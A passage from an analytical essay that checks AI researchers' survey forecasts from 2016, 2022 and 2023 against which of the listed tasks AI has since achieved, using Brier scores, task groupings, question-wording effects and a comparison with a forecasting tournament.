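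But six of the 13 tasks had probably been met before the survey: simple Python code, the history essay, questions with no settled answer, transcription, poker and the Atari games. Respondents who predicted a wait for these tasks misjudged what AI could already do rather than how fast it would progress. For the other 33 tasks, the forecasts implied seven successes within two years or ten within three, and AI has clearly met seven. On a strict reading, there is no sign that respondents underestimated what AI would newly achieve.

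### Brier scores

The Brier score also depends on which tasks AI met. A task given a 41% chance adds 0.35 to the total if AI met it and 0.16 if it didn't. The score is the total divided by 39, and lower is better.

With the probabilities in the table, the score is 0.21 if the disputed tasks count as not met and 0.41 if they count as met. Both scores count the two untested tasks as not met, and leaving those tasks out would change either score by only about 0.01 or 0.02. With other waiting times from within each range, the first score would still round to 0.21, but the second could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.45. Giving every task a 50% probability would score 0.25.

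The strict score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.22 that someone would have scored by giving every task a 33% chance, knowing that a third of the tasks would be met but not which ones. Respondents did have some idea of the order. AI has met eight of the 18 tasks with the earliest forecast dates (44%) and five of the other 21 (24%). Respondents' actual probabilities would probably score slightly better than this estimate, which treats the 18 earliest tasks alike, because respondents correctly put Python code and the history essay first.

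### Which kinds of task came early

The errors are clearer when the tasks are divided into groups.

| Group | Tasks | Expected | Met | Disputed | Not met | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and security | 4 | 1.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine-learning research | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics and physics | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fiction and songs | 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
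| Questions, essays and translation | 6 | 2.2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Speech, banking, images and video | 7 | 2.6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Games | 8 | 2.6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Robots | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the strict counts are within one task of the expected number, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Counting the disputed tasks as met changes the result much more. All 11 tasks in software, machine-learning research, mathematics and physics are either met or disputed, but the forecasts implied that only two or three would be met by now. Several of these disputes are about how much people helped the AI, and AI could settle them by repeating the work without help.

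Respondents were not too pessimistic about every kind of task. AI had already met two of the games tasks before the survey and has not clearly met another since. The running robot is the only success among the robot tasks. The lack of new successes in games doesn't necessarily mean that games are hard for current AI, because few labs still work on them.

### Why the early surprises come first

Some of the forecasts look badly wrong. Respondents expected the security patch and the race in the early 2030s, and AI did both by April 2026. But even perfect forecasts would produce some cases like these, so a list of them doesn't show that AI researchers are far too cautious.

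Even if the combined forecasts gave exactly the right probabilities, about 12 tasks would become feasible within three years, nearly all of them ahead of their predicted dates, because few of those dates fall before 2027. Other tasks would arrive late enough to balance them, but nobody could see that yet. If AI solves a famous open problem without help in 2027, we will know that year that the forecast of 2050 was 23 years too late. The forecast for wiring a house is 2040, so if that isn't feasible until 2060, we will have to wait until 2040 to find out that the forecast was too early.

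AI has already achieved three of the seven tasks with predicted dates between about 2030 and 2033. If the forecasts implied a 22% chance of early success for each task, and the tasks were independent, three or more successes would happen about 18% of the time. The true chance is higher because better language models help with many tasks at once. Three early successes are therefore only mild evidence that the forecasts were too late.

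The long-range tasks could provide much stronger evidence. The forecasts gave each of the five disputed tasks a 7% to 16% chance of being feasible by now. If independent graders decided that AI had met three of them, the same calculation would give that outcome only about a 1% chance. The disputes over human help in mathematics and machine-learning research therefore matter a lot for judging the respondents.

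Only the Angry Birds forecast might already have proved too early. It has the third-earliest date, which may have passed. Most of the others can't be fairly tested until late 2028, when the 18 earliest dates will all have passed. The forecasts imply that about ten of those 18 tasks will be feasible by then, and AI has already met eight.

### The 2016 forecasts, which have had longer to fail

Forecasts from the 2016 survey are a better test because more of their dates have passed. When Levermore scored them in early 2023, AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and the forecasts had implied about nine. Levermore estimated that figure by sorting the tasks into six groups, with probabilities from 5% to 90%, and adding up the probabilities for all the tasks. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21.

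Levermore also tested whether respondents would have done better with earlier or later dates. Making every waiting time 1.5 times longer or shorter gave worse scores, and so did a factor of 1.2. The same test on the estimated 2023 probabilities gives a much less definite result:

| Waiting times | 2016 forecasts, scored in 2023 | 2023 forecasts, disputed as not met | 2023 forecasts, disputed as met |
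|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| As predicted | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

If the disputed tasks count as not met, the 2023 forecasts would score about the same with earlier or later dates, so three years of results can't show whether respondents were too early or too late. If the disputed tasks count as met, earlier dates would clearly have scored better.

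Levermore's score has weaknesses too. It uses each forecast's last stated probability rather than a curve, so a task given a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% after five and a half. This made respondents look more cautious than they were. And 0.21 is again what a person would have scored by giving every task the same chance, 31% (10 out of 32). But when Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so respondents did know something about which areas would advance fastest. Even so, text and code had come earlier than they expected, and games and robots later.

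The tenth anniversary of that survey passed in the summer of 2026, so its ten-year forecasts can now be checked. In an early summary of the results, Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent thought AI was more likely than not to achieve either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years, depending on how the question was worded. AI has now achieved 11 of the 32, and whether it has achieved another 14 is disputed.

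Respondents gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, according to the median answers that Levermore lists. AI has met two of these, factoid questions and poker. Three are disputed: grouping objects, sorting lists and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. AI has not met the other four: telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry. Well-calibrated forecasters should miss about one in ten such predictions, rather than four or more in nine.

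They made the opposite mistake on the Putnam, giving AI only a 10% chance even after 15 years. It took less than ten.

Straight lines between the 10%, 50% and 90% answers give a rough probability for each task at the ten-year mark, with 95% used for tasks whose 90% date had already passed. These probabilities imply a total of 18 or 19 tasks by 2026, between the strict count of 11 and the loose count of 25. But their rough Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.36 on the strict count and 0.32 on the loose one, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The total was reasonable, but confident misses on games, laundry and telephone banking made the score worse. These answers all come from the fixed-probabilities wording. The fixed-years answers were more cautious and might have scored better.

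### Waiting times for tasks that AI could already do

The October 2023 survey included all ten tasks that Levermore had counted as met in early 2023, and respondents still predicted future dates for them. For example, their forecasts were about 2030 to 2033 for explaining a machine's moves and about 2028 to 2030 for sorting lists.

Alexander had noticed the same problem in the 2022 survey. Its respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus beat professionals, and to write simple Python code in 2025, although AI had already done so in 2021. By Alexander's count, AI had achieved nine of the tasks by 2023, all earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. The correlation between the expected and actual order of the tasks was only 0.1 to 0.2. Alexander called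 the round "exceptionally poor" and suspected that the good results from 2016 had been partly luck.

One possible explanation is that respondents read the tasks strictly. A researcher might reasonably say that a language model trained on thousands of sorting programs had received more than "a specification" and a few examples, so it hadn't done the Python task as worded. Four of Levermore's ten tasks are disputed for similar reasons: grouping objects, sorting lists, open-ended questions and explaining moves. But strict reading can't explain why respondents expected a wait for poker, since that task's wording is short and the evidence was already four years old.

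Many respondents may also not have known about the results. Each got four tasks at random, so a specialist in medical images could have been asked about StarCraft, poker, LEGO and pop songs. Researchers can publish at a leading conference without following all of AI, and a 16-minute questionnaire leaves little time to look things up.

A third explanation is that the questions make it hard to answer that a task is already feasible. The fixed-probabilities wording asks how many years it will be until a task is feasible, which suggests that it isn't yet. Alexander notes that a few people did answer zero, but others may have seen an old achievement on the list and assumed that they had misunderstood the task. The earliest date in the fixed-years wording is 2033. If someone believes AI can already win at poker but cautiously answers 95% for that date, ten years away, a curve of shape 1 through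 that point reaches 50% only after 2.3 years.

However, this effect can't be the main reason for long waits. The two wordings have equal weight, so if everyone who saw the fixed-probabilities wording had answered zero, the combined forecast would have started at 50% or more. When the forecast date is several years away, many of those people must have answered more than zero.

Alexander used ChatGPT to test whether respondents had simply been confused by questions about tasks AI had already done. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed and, in Alexander's view, achieved five more of the tasks. AI hadn't done these five when respondents answered, but the right forecast was still "almost immediately". Respondents had forecast waits of about four, five, five, nine and ten years, much the same as for other hard-sounding tasks. Whether ChatGPT achieved three of the five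 is disputed on a strict reading, which weakens the test. The other two are answering factoid questions and answering questions with no settled answer, and the ten-year forecast for the second was clearly far too long.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable, such as five years for a moderately hard problem, and would choose the same one whenever they were asked. If so, the predicted date gets a year later every year. From 2016 to 2022, the median task's predicted date moved three years later, halfway between this pattern and a fixed date. The explanation also fits the good results from 2016, because a habitual guess of six or seven years happened to be about right for several tasks that year.

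### How the dates moved between surveys

From 2022 to 2023 the pattern reversed. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average date moved 1.0 year earlier. Because the surveys were about 14 months apart, the average time from survey to forecast date fell by more than two years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023, so respondents were probably reacting to real progress.

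Respondents seem to have changed their forecasts in the right direction. The chart of these changes ranks tasks by how far their forecasts moved, with bestselling fiction, the newly discovered language and the Putnam at one end and StarCraft, LEGO and laundry at the other. The order suggests that respondents came to expect many language and mathematics tasks sooner and several game and robotics tasks later, which roughly matches how AI has developed since.

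In contrast, 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared between the 2016 and 2023 surveys had later dates in 2023. Some delay was justified, because respondents in 2016 had expected AI to complete the StarCraft and laundry tasks within about five years. But poker also got a later date, although AI had completed that task on time. Respondents to the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had, so opinion did not simply become more cautious between 2016 and the release of ChatGPT.

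Bestselling fiction is an exception to the delays, as its forecast date has moved at least 16 years earlier since 2016. Alexander's figures show that the forecasts for the Putnam and publishable theorems also moved a lot between 2016 and 2022, by 24 and 29 years respectively. Researchers therefore changed their minds most about the tasks that once seemed most remote, and AI has still been faster on the Putnam than they expected.

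### How the wording changes the answer

The two question wordings can produce very different forecasts. In 2023, people who saw the fixed-years wording gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 34 years, while people who saw the fixed-probabilities wording gave the same chance within 17 years. The survey assigned the wordings at random, so the wording must have caused nearly all of the difference.

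The forecasts for a Top 40 song show this effect in a single task. According to Levermore, respondents in 2016 who had to name a year gave AI an even chance of producing such a song within ten years. Those who had to give a probability for ten years said 27.5%. On a curve of shape 1, that implies an even chance after about 22 years, so the change in the question's wording more than doubles the forecast wait.

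A likely reason is that people take the named years as a hint. Someone who has never thought about AI and pop songs sees the numbers 10, 20 and 50 and may assume that a typical answer lies among them. People may also be reluctant to put 95% on anything within ten years, even if they would write "5" when asked for the number of years.

The fixed-years wording doesn't always give later dates. Levermore checked ten tasks from 2016 and found that it gave later dates for five, the same date for three and earlier dates for two. Grace and colleagues say in their preprint that they don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. This is sensible, but it makes each predicted date depend partly on the choice of questions. If the survey had used only the fixed-probabilities wording, most dates would probably be earlier, and the early successes would look less surprising.

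### Forecasts from a tournament

Other forecasters have also been too slow on language and mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people predicted risks and trends. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared their probabilities with what had happened:

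| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For comparison, the estimated 2023 probabilities for the 13 tasks that AI has achieved average about 34%. This doesn't necessarily mean the survey respondents were better forecasters, because they answered a year later, after ChatGPT's release, and were asked about different things. Their average also leaves out the tasks that AI failed to do, which makes them look more cautious than they were.

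The benchmark results avoid part of the timing problem because a forecast of a test score on a set date can turn out too high or too low when that date arrives. All three forecasts were too low. The Olympiad forecast is still affected, because it was for the year AI would win gold and could be resolved this soon only if AI won early.

The tournament offered incentives for accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, whereas the survey paid people only for taking part. Incentives and forecasting experience evidently weren't enough to prevent the errors on AI. Across the 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend.

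Participants were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. All four of the tournament's AI results concern language or mathematics, the part of the survey where AI has come earliest relative to the forecasts. None resembles the laundry or StarCraft tasks, on which respondents in 2016 were much too optimistic.
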